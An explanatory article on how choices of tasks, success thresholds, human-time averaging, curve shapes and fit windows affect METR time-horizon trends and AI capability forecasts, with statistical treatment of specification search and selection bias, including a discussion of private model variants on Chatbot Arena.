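# How choices of tasks, thresholds and time windows affect AI capability forecasts

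## How a capability trend is calculated and where choices enter

Forecasts of AI progress are often based on a trend line. Researchers test a series of AI models on the same tasks, plot each result against the model's release date, fit a curve through the points and extend it. To do this, they must first choose the tasks, define success, time people on the same work, and decide which models and years to include. A complete set of these choices is a specification, and other reasonable specifications would have produced different lines. Choosing one without recording the alternatives amounts to an implicit search over possible results, even if unintentionally.

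The best-known trend line of this kind is from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. In March 2025 it introduced the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the 50% time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The first version put the doubling time at 212 days, and a revision that added OpenAI's o3 put it at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. METR publishes its data and analysis code, so anyone can reproduce the estimate.

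### From test runs to a curve for each model

The calculation starts with a suite of 170 tasks. Ninety-seven come from HCAST, a collection of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that take people from a minute to about 30 hours. Seven come from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that take eight hours each. METR wrote the other 66, which take between one and 30 seconds, because the older models GPT-2 and GPT-3 scored zero on anything longer. One of these short tasks is to pick which of four files most likely contains a password, while one of the long tasks is to write custom graphics-chip code that makes a Python program run 30 times faster.

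METR then assigned each task a length. For HCAST, it timed paid professionals and kept 286 successful attempts out of roughly 460. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. METR estimated the length of tasks that nobody had completed under test conditions. Every RE-Bench task counts as eight hours, and METR's own employees provided the times for the very short tasks.

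Each model attempts each task about eight times, inside software that lets it run commands and read the output, and every attempt ends as a pass or a fail. METR fits a logistic curve to those results, separately for each model:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is 1/2, which is why h is the 50% horizon. Another way to write the same curve is that the log-odds of success equal β × (ln h − ln t). The fitting program looks for the h and β that maximise

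Σ w × [S ln P + (1 − S) ln(1 − P)]

where S is the model's observed success rate on a task and w is the task's weight. The weight is 1/√n for a task from a family of n similar tasks. A family of 16 variants therefore counts as much as four unrelated tasks. With equal weights it would count as 16, and with weights of 1/n as one.

The curve is related to item response theory, the statistics behind standardised exams. Exam statisticians infer a question's difficulty from people's answers. METR instead sets a task's difficulty equal to the logarithm of the time humans take to complete it, so the difficulty scale depends entirely on these times, and errors in them affect h.

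### The horizon at other success rates

The same curve gives a horizon at any success threshold p. Setting P(success) equal to p and rearranging gives (t/h)^β = 1/p − 1, and so

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At p = 0.5 the bracket equals 1 and the answer is h. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4.

Calculating with the formula requires knowing the base of the logarithm, and the sources differ. Kwa and colleagues write "log" without a base. The threshold formula, from METR's March note on modelling assumptions (2026), holds for natural logarithms. But METR's published average for β, roughly 0.6, comes from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025), where the unit is one doubling of task length. (The article equates a β of 0.25 with failure odds that are multiplied by 1.28 per doubling, and e^0.25 is 1.28.) Dividing 0.6 by ln 2 gives about 0.87 in natural-log units. The 80% horizon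 is then h × (1/4)^(1/0.87), or about a fifth of the 50% horizon. Putting 0.6 straight into the natural-log formula gives about a tenth, half the correct value.

A model with a 50% horizon of one hour and this average slope has an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a 20% horizon of about five hours. The ratio varies among real models. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and in their first version Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 59 minutes at 50% and about 15 at 80%. The formula also gives a 99% horizon, 18 seconds in this example, but METR does not report one. Thomas Kwa, writing for METR (2026), estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% broken or mislabelled.

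A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may always succeed at some of them and always fail at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it posts current measurements, reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

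### From horizons to a doubling time

The last step is an ordinary straight-line fit of log horizon against release date. If the line rises by b doublings per day, the doubling time is 1/b days. At the central estimate of 207 days, horizons grow about 3.4-fold a year. At the ends of the interval, 166 and 240 days, they grow 4.6-fold and 2.9-fold. Going from one hour to a working month of 167 hours takes 7.4 doublings, or 4.2 years at the central estimate, 3.4 at the fast end and 4.9 at the slow end.

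An error in a trend's slope can shift a forecast much more than an error in its level. Kwa and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's model o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts the one-month horizon about 4.8 years after o1's release. If every horizon is really half as long as measured, the date is one doubling later, or 0.6 years. If the doubling time is really twice as long, the date is 4.8 years later. An analysis choice that changes all horizons by the same factor therefore has a fairly small effect on the forecast. Choices that change the horizons of old and new models by different factors can cause much larger errors, because they change the slope.

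### What the confidence interval covers

The interval of 166 to 240 days comes from a hierarchical bootstrap. A bootstrap estimates how much a result depends on which data happened to be sampled, by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data. METR's version first draws task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others are left out. Within each drawn family it draws tasks the same way, and for each drawn task it draws runs. After each draw, METR recomputes the weights and refits the curves, and the 95% interval spans the middle 95% of the results. Drawing whole families matters because models tend to succeed or fail on similar tasks together, and treating those tasks as independent would make the interval too narrow. Kwa estimated that reproducing the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for the intervals.

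The resulting interval measures how much the estimate depends on which families, tasks and runs were sampled. That dependence can be large. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR first reported a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. But every redraw uses the same agent software, scoring cut-offs, way of averaging human times and logistic curve, so the interval does not account for how another method might have changed the estimate. It also treats the time humans need for each task as exactly known. And the redraws use only tasks already in the suite, so they cannot include kinds of work that METR never tested.

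Kwa and colleagues examined some of this separately. For each of several sources of error, including noise in the human times and the weighting of task families, they perturbed the data 10,000 times and looked at how the forecast date for a one-month horizon moved. They warned that systematic biases and alternative methods might matter more than any of these sources of error.

Bootstrap resampling cannot reveal an error shared by every fit, such as one that METR corrected in March 2026. Its fitting code had included a penalty on steep curves, a common technique called regularisation, which made every curve slightly too shallow. According to METR's note on modelling assumptions, removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had a smaller effect on earlier ones.

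### Ten places where a choice enters

In the order in which an analyst meets them, the choices are these.

1. Tasks. METR uses software and research problems that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding problems from open-source projects, and METR (2026) later moved to a suite of 228 tasks, noting that it had no rigid criteria for which tasks to add.
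2. Agent software. METR ran most of the early models in one basic program but gave o1 and o1-preview different ones, because they seemed to struggle with using tools. It now picks the software for each new model after trials on a separate set of development tasks.
3. Scoring cut-off. Some tasks yield a score between 0 and 1, and METR sets by hand the score that counts as a pass. When Kwa and colleagues used the raw scores instead, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose to nearly two hours. They thought this overstated the model's ability, since collecting half marks on most tasks is easier than matching a human half the time.
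4. Human cohort. The people METR timed were skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average and no prior knowledge of the project. Top engineers would have been faster, and so would people who already knew the code.
5. Averaging of times. Suppose three people finish a task in one, two and eight hours. The geometric mean is 2.5 hours and the arithmetic mean is 3.7. Across METR's data, Kwa estimated, the arithmetic mean would lengthen tasks by about 25%.
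6. Success-rate curve. METR uses the logistic curve, fitted by maximum likelihood. Its note on modelling assumptions tries 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and smoothers that assume no formula at all.
7. Success threshold. METR reports 50% and 80%. Since a single two-parameter curve yields both, they are not independent measurements: a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a flatter curve and a lower 80% horizon.
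8. Models included. The headline trend uses only models near the front of the field at release. Of 33 models measured on the original suite, METR counted 17 as state of the art. It does not test every notable release, and it cautions readers against treating its measurements as a complete record.
9. Fit window. The 2025 headline starts with GPT-2 in 2019. METR has also reported trends that start in 2023 and in 2024.
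10. Growth curve. A straight line through log horizons assumes exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues found that linear and hyperbolic curves fitted badly, and they avoided more flexible ones for fear of overfitting about a dozen points. A later outside reanalysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to METR's newer data and found that they matched the past about equally well while disagreeing strongly about the future.

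Another choice is how to treat failed human attempts, which METR drops when it calculates how long a task takes people. In AXRP's podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, co-author David Rein said that there were different reasonable ways to define this length. He said that a competent person's failure is evidence that a task is hard, but that using this evidence well would take more attempts per task than METR had. Kwa and colleagues add that METR's pay scheme encouraged people to give up early and move on to tasks where they expected to earn more, so many failures had little to do with difficulty. Both reasons are good, but dropping failures probably makes the lengths too short for the longest tasks, where often fewer than half of attempts succeeded. In its comparison of domains, METR instead adjusted human times for human success rates where it had them. For OSWorld, a test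 of computer use, it divided every time by 0.72 because people completed about 72% of the tasks.

### How much can vary in running a model

Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, examined each stage of running a model on a test and found choices at every one. Its main example is GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions that is among the simplest benchmarks. Four widely used testing programs word the instructions differently, and their default temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are, range from 0 to 1. These differences made little difference on this test: OpenAI's open model gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% across settings, and repeated runs with identical settings varied about as much.

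When a test has a model work through a long task with tools, the result can depend on the agent software. Epoch AI found that changing only this software moved results on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model. Using the same software for all models makes comparisons fair but may hold some models back. Tuning the software to each model comes closer to showing its best performance but makes models harder to compare.

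The way a tester accesses a model can also change its score, and the tester may not notice. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-percentage-point difference on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, between its own programming interface and the standard one. When Epoch AI ran the same open models through different hosting companies, some returned empty or cut-off answers and others refused requests under load. Epoch AI counted those errors as wrong answers, which it does not normally do for published results, so its comparison shows how much such errors can lower scores in an unchecked run more than how wrong published scores are. Hosts also served a newer model noticeably worse than an established one. That pattern would matter for a trend line because the newest models are at its end, where a few artificially low scores can reduce the slope.

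METR's change of software shows roughly how much the choice of software can move a time horizon. In 2026 METR moved from its in-house system, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and ran five models on the original tasks in both. The horizon of o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and that of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes. All the new values lay inside the old uncertainty intervals, and METR attributed most of the differences between its old and new published horizons to the change of tasks and to chance. But GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in the old system, so some of the change came from the software.

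### How the options multiply

The number of possible specifications grows quickly because each choice combines with all the others. A modest count takes only six of the ten choice points:

| Choice point | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Task suite | METR's 170 tasks; its later 228; SWE-bench Verified | 3 |
| Success threshold | 20%; 50%; 80% | 3 |
| Fit window | from 2019; from 2023; from 2024; from the release of o1 | 4 |
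| Success-rate curve | the standard logistic and METR's 11 alternatives | 12 |
| Human times | geometric mean; arithmetic mean; a method that counts failures | 3 |
| Growth curve | exponential; accelerating; levelling off | 3 |

Multiplying the number of options at each point gives 3 × 3 × 4 × 12 × 3 × 3 = 3,888 combinations. Two options at each of the four remaining points (agent software, scoring cut-off, human cohort and models included) would raise the total to 62,208.

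These totals somewhat overstate the number of distinct, usable analyses. Some combinations are impossible. For example, Kwa and colleagues' SWE-bench results begin only in late 2023, so they cannot give a trend from 2019. A curve that levels off is also hard to fit when the window contains only a handful of models. Many of the remaining specifications would give nearly the same answer because they share most of their data, and METR found that dropping the family weights or the very short tasks changed horizons by less than 10%. The figure of 3,888 therefore counts possible analyses and does not measure how much their results differ. It does show that a single published trend line represents a small share of those analyses, and choosing among so many can distort an estimate even when each one is sound.

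None of this implies misconduct. METR states openly that it uses the geometric mean and gives a statistical reason: human times are roughly log-normal, and the geometric mean predicts model performance better. Even so, the arithmetic mean would have given task lengths about 25% longer. Kwa wrote that METR had made "reasonable choices, but there were certainly judgement calls", and that consistency mattered most. The 2025 paper refers to "many somewhat arbitrary choices" and lists variations that METR tried, such as other curve fits, other measures of difficulty, the best or worst human time for each task, and the removal of RE-Bench. METR found the results largely robust. It also disclosed that it had run these checks on a slightly earlier version of the analysis and used them to settle the final method. METR therefore chose the published method after trying alternatives, at least some of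 which it reported.

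## What choosing among many possible analyses does to an estimate

A trend line based on one of many possible specifications can mislead in three ways. An analyst may run several specifications and report the most striking result. An analyst may run only one but settle its details after seeing the data, so that different data would have led to a different analysis. Or an analyst may fix one reasonable specification in advance but report an interval that covers only sampling error.

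Picking the most striking result biases the estimate, and letting the data guide the choice of analysis can also bias it. Fixing one specification in advance doesn't favour a fast or slow trend, but it makes the estimate look too certain, because the interval leaves out how much estimates differ across specifications. Here, "search inflation" means both the bias and the false precision.

### Four small freedoms in a psychology experiment

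In the classic demonstration, *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) gave the name "researcher degrees of freedom" to the decisions researchers make while collecting and analysing data, such as when to stop collecting and which variables to control for. They simulated experiments with 20 observations per condition in which the treatment had no effect, so a single test at the usual 5% level would wrongly find an effect in 5% of them. They then allowed four common freedoms in the analysis and counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant, over 15,000 simulated samples.

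| Freedom | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| A: two outcome measures, tested separately and averaged | 9.5% |
| B: ten more observations per condition if the first test fails | 7.7% |
| C: controlling for gender, or testing its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| D: running three conditions and dropping one, or not | 12.6% |
| A and B | 14.4% |
| A, B and C | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

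If the options combine freely, they allow about 3 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 72 analyses. With 72 independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 97.5%. The simulated rate is lower, at 61%, because the analyses share most of their data. About 18 independent tests would give the same rate.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment and reported the impossible result that listening to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" made students almost a year and a half younger than listening to another song did (p = 0.040). They had checked the results after roughly every ten participants, left a third song out of the report, and controlled for the father's age, which they chose from the many questions they had asked. Without that control, p was 0.33.

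The 61% applies to a researcher who uses all four freedoms and reports whichever analysis gives a significant result. It does not measure how often real researchers do this, although *Estimating the False Discovery Risk of Psychology Science* (Replication Index, 2022) points out that many later articles cited the paper that reported the figure as a sign that false positives are common. The figure also does not carry over to capability trends, where the question is how fast time horizons grow, not whether they grow. But there too, a few ordinary choices that each have little effect alone can distort an estimate badly when combined.

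### One analysis can still depend on the data

Researchers accused of picking a result from many possible analyses often reply that they ran only one. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that this is not enough. They write a test as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ is the set of analysis choices. A researcher who fixes φ in advance avoids the problem, while one who computes T for many values of φ and reports the best result is fishing. In the intermediate case, T(y; φ(y)), the researcher computes only one test but makes choices that depend on the data.

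Gelman and Loken give the example of a study that found women were three times more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers said they had set out to test one specific hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken believed them. But they combined red and pink after collecting the data, and a difference in only one colour would also have fit the theory. They compared days 6 to 14 of the cycle with all other days, while another team, publishing in the same journal in the same year, compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25. Each choice can seem like the only sensible one to someone who sees a single data set.

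METR replaced its standard agent software for o1 and o1-preview after the models seemed to struggle with tools. It would presumably have kept the standard software if they had used tools well, so the choice depended on their performance. Switching software only when a model struggles can raise its time horizon but will rarely lower it. Both models were near the end of the trend line at the time, so any effect probably made the line steeper. The decision was still sensible, since unsuitable software gives misleadingly low results. METR later began choosing software on separate development tasks, which removes much of this bias because the choice no longer depends on the scores used in the trend.

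Gelman and Loken add that having many possible analyses matters much less where real differences are large and measurement error is small. Analysis choices are therefore unlikely to overturn the broad finding that time horizons rose from seconds to hours. A doubling time estimated from a dozen or so models is less secure, because one analysis choice could easily change it by 20%.

### An interval from one specification

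If an analyst picks one specification at random and never looks at another, the estimated pace of progress is as likely to be too fast as too slow. Its error comes from both the sample of tasks and runs and the random choice of specification. If these two sources are independent, their variances add.

In an invented example, the estimated doubling time is 7 months. Its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.10 from sampling and 0.15 from the choice among reasonable specifications. The usual 95% interval, which reflects only sampling, runs from 5.8 to 8.5 months. Including both sources raises the standard deviation to √(0.10² + 0.15²) = 0.18 and widens the interval to 4.9–10.0 months. A larger test suite would reduce the 0.10 but not the 0.15, so the more data an analyst has, the larger the share of the uncertainty that the usual interval leaves out.

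### How far the best of K results lies from the truth

The bias from picking the most striking result has a standard formula. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true doubling time is 7 months, and an analyst tries K specifications and reports the shortest doubling time. The logarithm of each estimate follows a normal distribution around ln 7 with a standard deviation σ of 0.15, so each specification is unbiased on its own but typically off by about 15%.

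Let c be the average value of the largest of K independent draws from a standard normal distribution. For two draws c is 0.56, for ten it is 1.54 and for 100 it is 2.51. By symmetry, the smallest of the K logarithms lies on average 0.15 × c below ln 7. With 100 specifications, the corresponding doubling time is

7 × exp(−0.15 × 2.51) ≈ 4.8 months

Real specifications share most of their data, so their errors move together. Suppose that any two have a correlation of ρ. The estimate d from specification k can then be written as

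ln d = ln 7 + σ × (√ρ × Z + √(1 − ρ) × e)

where Z is an error common to all specifications and e is specification k's own error, all of them independent standard normal variables. The variance is σ² × (ρ + 1 − ρ) = σ², as before. Two specifications have only Z in common, so their covariance is σ²ρ and their correlation is ρ, as required. Picking the fastest result cannot exploit Z, which shifts every estimate by the same amount and averages zero. It can exploit only the separate errors, whose standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). The bias in the logarithm therefore shrinks by the factor √(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.8 the factor is 0.447, and the fastest of 100 comes out at

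7 × exp(−0.15 × 0.447 × 2.51) ≈ 5.9 months

| Specifications tried | Fastest doubling time, independent | Fastest doubling time, correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 months | 7.0 months |
| 5 | 5.9 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 5.6 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| 3,888 | 4.1 | 5.5 |

Choosing the most extreme of a hundred estimates with a correlation of 0.8 adds about as much bias as choosing the most extreme of five independent ones. That is still enough to matter in a forecast. Going from a one-hour time horizon to a working month takes 4.3 years if the horizon doubles every 7 months, 3.6 years if it doubles every 5.9 months, and 3.0 years if it doubles every 4.8 months.

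The spread of results, σ, matters more than the number of specifications, K, because c grows very slowly with K. Doubling σ to 0.30 moves the fastest of 100 independent results from 4.8 to 3.3 months, a bigger change than going from 100 specifications to 3,888. One unusual choice of tasks could therefore distort the estimate more than dozens of small variations in curve fitting.

A forking path can produce the same bias even when the analyst runs only one fit. An analyst who looks at a chart and starts the fit later whenever the later points look steeper will get the faster of two possible trends. If the two fits were independent, the average result would be 6.4 months instead of 7.

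High correlation limits this kind of bias, but it can also hide an error that all the specifications share. At ρ = 0.8, the common error Z has a standard deviation of 0.13 in the logarithm, while the specifications scatter around one another by only 0.07. An analyst who ran all 100 would see close agreement around a value that could easily be 13% wrong. Agreement between specifications shows that the choice among them mattered little, but it is weak evidence that their shared answer is correct.

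### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documents unreported selection in AI benchmarking, though the selection is among models, not trend analyses. On the website Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Singh, Nan and colleagues found that companies could test several private variants of a model there and publish only the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons and prompted the anonymous models to identify their developers. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. These attributions are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

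In an experiment reported in "The Leaderboard Illusion", two copies of the same Cohere model, entered in Chatbot Arena under different names, scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The site's operators, Arena, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals and differed only by noise. That is correct, but a company exploits this noise when it keeps the higher of two scores. Singh and colleagues simulated how much this adds and gave two inconsistent figures, a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. By the formula above, these imply that the variants' scores had standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. The operators objected in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure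 7*, that the assumed variance determined the whole result and that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error.

The objection is fair, and the appendix of *The Leaderboard Illusion* has enough information to separate the two. After 3,000 votes, random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points. Singh and colleagues calculated an average gain of 17.7 points from picking the highest-scoring of 50 identical copies, but their approximation is an upper limit. The exact average for 50 draws is 2.25 standard deviations, or 14 points. Arena's own simulation gave about 11, so the two sides nearly agree on the gain from noise alone.

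Larger gains come mostly from real differences between the variants. If the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an example from the same appendix, the best of 50 will beat the average by about 47 points. Random error accounts for only about 4 points, and the other 43 come from finding a variant that voters really do prefer. The operators see that as a benefit, since helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. Singh and colleagues see it as an unfair advantage, because a company with weaker models can overtake a stronger rival that enters only once. The programmer Simon Willison also criticized the operators' first response, saying that unpublished scores hide useful information about how well each company is doing.

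Arena also denied any favouritism, saying that all providers could test several variants and that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Its main defence was that new votes after a model's release gradually reduce the part of its score that came from luck. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The April 2026 version of Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows multiple private variants, but treats the score of any model tested before release as preliminary until enough new votes have arrived.

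A company that tests 27 variants of a model may find a better one, but an analyst who tries 27 specifications on the same results cannot change the true doubling time. Any speedup that comes from picking the fastest estimate is therefore error. New data help in both cases, but a leaderboard gets thousands of votes within weeks, while a capability trend gains only a few data points a year from frontier models.

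### Corrections that need a record of the trials

Finance has faced this problem for decades, because anyone can test thousands of trading strategies on the same price history. *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) illustrates it with an old swindle. A newsletter publisher tells half the readers that the market will rise next week and the other half that it will fall, then repeats the split each week among only those who received the correct prediction. After ten weeks, one in 1,024 of the original readers has seen ten correct forecasts in a row.

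White's remedy, the reality check, tests whether the best of many forecasting models beats a benchmark by more than luck would explain.

1. For every model tried, record how much better or worse than the benchmark it did in each period.
2. Average these differences for each model and note the largest average.
3. Resample the periods at random, in blocks so that neighbouring periods stay together, and use the same resampled periods for all the models.
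4. Subtract each model's original average from its resampled one, so that no model has a real advantage, and again note the largest value.
5. Repeat many times. The p-value is the share of these largest values that exceed the one from the real data.

Because every model is tested on the same resampled periods, the method accounts for the correlation between the models' results without anyone having to estimate ρ. But it needs the complete results of every model tried, including the failures. White notes that accounting for other people's searches requires their results as well. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1998), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, could apply the method to rules for trading on past prices because they had the full set of rules from which the successful ones came.

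The deflated Sharpe ratio needs less information. The Sharpe ratio is a strategy's average return above a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of that return. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) corrects it for the number of strategies tried. The method calculates the highest ratio that N worthless strategies would be expected to produce, which is c from the earlier calculation multiplied by the spread of the ratios. It subtracts this from the observed ratio and divides the difference by the standard error, with an allowance for returns that are not normally distributed. The result is a probability that the strategy has real merit. If strategies resemble one another, N should be the effective number of independent trials, which analysts can estimate by clustering similar strategies.

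### Why these corrections do not work for a capability trend

In the invented example, an analyst who knew that 4.8 months was the fastest of 100 independent results could simply undo the bias and recover 7 months. Small changes in what the analyst believes about the search give other answers:

| Belief about how the 4.8 months arose | Corrected doubling time |
|---|---|
| One specification, fixed in advance | 4.8 months |
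| Fastest of 100, correlation 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Fastest of 20, independent | 6.4 |
| Fastest of 100, independent | 7.0 |
| Fastest of 1,000, independent | 7.8 |

For a real capability trend, nobody has the information to choose between such rows. The list of options has no natural end, because another analyst could always add task suites or growth curves to the 3,888 combinations counted earlier. Sullivan and colleagues could write down their full set of trading rules because each rule was a precise formula applied to the same prices. A new task suite requires new measurements, and nobody can say in advance how far its results will lie from the existing ones. This gap is serious because the bias depends more on the spread of the results than on the number of options.

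The choices also depend on one another, and some combinations cannot be fitted. Two specifications that differ only in how they average human times will agree closely, but two that use different tasks may hardly agree, so a single ρ cannot describe every pair.

Researchers usually don't record the options they reject. METR's list of the variations it tried is better than most, but it does not record every result and the reason for each decision. Much of the selection also happens outside METR, as forecasters choose which of its published trends to extend and commentators choose which forecast to repeat. Simmons and colleagues rejected statistical corrections for a similar reason. When nobody knows which analytic choices contributed to a finding, or how many, there is no right size for the correction, and researchers have to make yet another choice to pick one.

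The bias also depends on what the analyst was selecting for. The calculation assumes an analyst who wants the fastest trend, but one who wants to reassure people would choose the slowest. An analyst who prefers a straight line would select for good fit, which might not bias the doubling time but would make growth look more regular than it is. An analyst who trusts a method more when it agrees with an earlier estimate would pull new results towards that estimate, so successive studies would seem to confirm each other. Someone who sees only the published trend cannot tell how the analysis was chosen, and so cannot tell in which direction to correct it.

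An analyst can limit how much the choice of specification could have affected an estimate by running every specification on an agreed list, even without knowing how many the original analyst tried or what result they wanted. If all of them give a doubling time between 5 and 8 months, then choosing among them cannot have moved the published figure outside that range. Multiverse analysis, which other sciences have used for this purpose, rests on the same idea. The limit holds only for the specifications on the list, and an error common to all of them would remain.

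## Refitting the same test results with other success thresholds and curves

An analyst can use METR's public data to recalculate time horizons while keeping the same tasks, human times and model results. The calculation involves two choices, the success rate at which to read off the horizon and the shape of the success-rate curve.

### Doubling times at 50% and 80%

Kwa and colleagues compared the 50% and 80% horizons to check whether choosing 50% had affected the long-run trend. They found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the much shorter 80% horizon every 204 days.

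The check is weak, because both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve. Taking logarithms of the threshold formula gives

ln(80% horizon) = ln h − (ln 4)/β

On a logarithmic chart, the 80% trend therefore runs parallel to the 50% trend unless the slope β rises or falls steadily with release date. Even a clear drift in β would barely change the 80% trend. Suppose the 80% horizon had been a quarter of the 50% horizon for GPT-2 in 2019 and a sixth for o3 in 2025. The 50% horizon doubled about 10.9 times in the 2,250 days between those releases, and the 80% horizon would have doubled 10.3 times. Its doubling time would be 219 days, which is inside METR's interval of 166 to 240 days.

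Thomas Kwa of METR has since described the 80% horizon as "kind of an afterthought". He would prefer a spline, a flexible curve made of several joined pieces, but thought the suite had too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters.

The doubling times at the 50% and 80% success thresholds differ when the fitted curve is less constrained. Gulyas (2026), in *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, refitted the results of 18 AI models released between March 2023 and December 2025. The logistic curve gave a doubling time of 121 days at both thresholds. Isotonic regression, which assumes only that success never rises as tasks get longer, gave 130 days at 50% and 111 days at 80%. With 18 models, the gap could easily be chance, but the exact match under the logistic curve is partly due to the choice of curve.

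The choice of threshold can greatly change how a single model compares with earlier ones. Claude Opus 4.5 set a record at the 50% success threshold, with a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* points out that its time horizon at 80% was 27 minutes, about the same as that of older models. A sudden acceleration would therefore appear only in the 50% results.

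### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at about 16 hours or more, and some commentators concluded that the model had become too capable for the test to measure. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, answered that this was true only at an arbitrary threshold. "50% is a low bar", he wrote, and the same tasks leave plenty of room to measure improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers unreliability the central problem of generative AI, and a chart of 50% horizons doesn't measure it. Without data at 95% or 99%, he added, nobody knows whether horizons at those thresholds will keep rising.

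METR agrees that some work needs a success rate far above 50%. Kwa wrote that tasks where errors have serious consequences or are hard to detect may need success rates above 98% before automation is worthwhile. But measuring a 99% horizon would require the large, almost error-free suite that Kwa described. If errors in the tasks capped every model's success rate at 98%, every model's estimated 99% horizon would be zero. METR adds that the tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on.

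METR nevertheless expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. The weakness of the comparison between those two trends also weakens this argument.

If the trends at different success thresholds are parallel, a stricter threshold delays the forecast without changing the growth rate. An 80% horizon that is a fifth of the 50% horizon reaches any given length 2.3 doublings later, or 1.3 years at 207 days per doubling. With a logistic curve of METR's average slope, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of the 50% horizon, a delay of 7.6 doublings, or 4.3 years. Marcus's objection therefore applies most to treating a 16-hour horizon as a measure of dependable work. It applies less to the doubling time, though there is little evidence that horizons at stricter thresholds grow as fast.

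### A penalty that flattened every curve

Before METR corrected its penalty on steep curves on 3 March 2026, its program maximised, for each model,

C × (weighted log-likelihood) − β²

with C set to 10. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the statistician Alexander Barry explained the mistake and tested other parts of the method. The corrected program sets C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

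Flattening the fitted curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon and shortens a weak model's. A strong model succeeds at most of the suite, so the data mainly determine the upper left of its curve, and a flatter curve from there falls to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails at most of the suite, so the data mainly determine the lower right of its curve, and a flatter curve through that region crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The penalty therefore tended to lengthen the horizons of the newest models and shorten those of the oldest, which makes a trend steeper. It also generally lowered 80% horizons.

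The correction probably had a modest effect on the doubling time. The largest cut METR reported for recent models was 20%. If a series doubles every 121 days for 1,000 days, lowering the newest end of the line by 20% and leaving the oldest end unchanged raises the doubling time to about 126 days.

Kwa and colleagues reported that the trend was not sensitive to regularisation. This may well have been true for the models they had, whose horizons were far below the length of the longest tasks. Newer models have horizons closer to that length, where there are fewer data to constrain the curve, so a robustness check made on one generation of models may not hold for the next.

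### How better results can lower the horizon

Even without the penalty, the fitted logistic curve tends to be too flat. A logistic curve's predicted success rate gets very close to 100% as tasks get shorter, but real models occasionally fail trivial tasks. Maximum likelihood fitting selects the curve with the highest log-likelihood, and a failure lowers that by 0.69 if the curve predicted 50% success but by 6.9 if it predicted 99.9%. The best-fitting curve is therefore flatter, which keeps its predictions for trivial tasks further below 100%.

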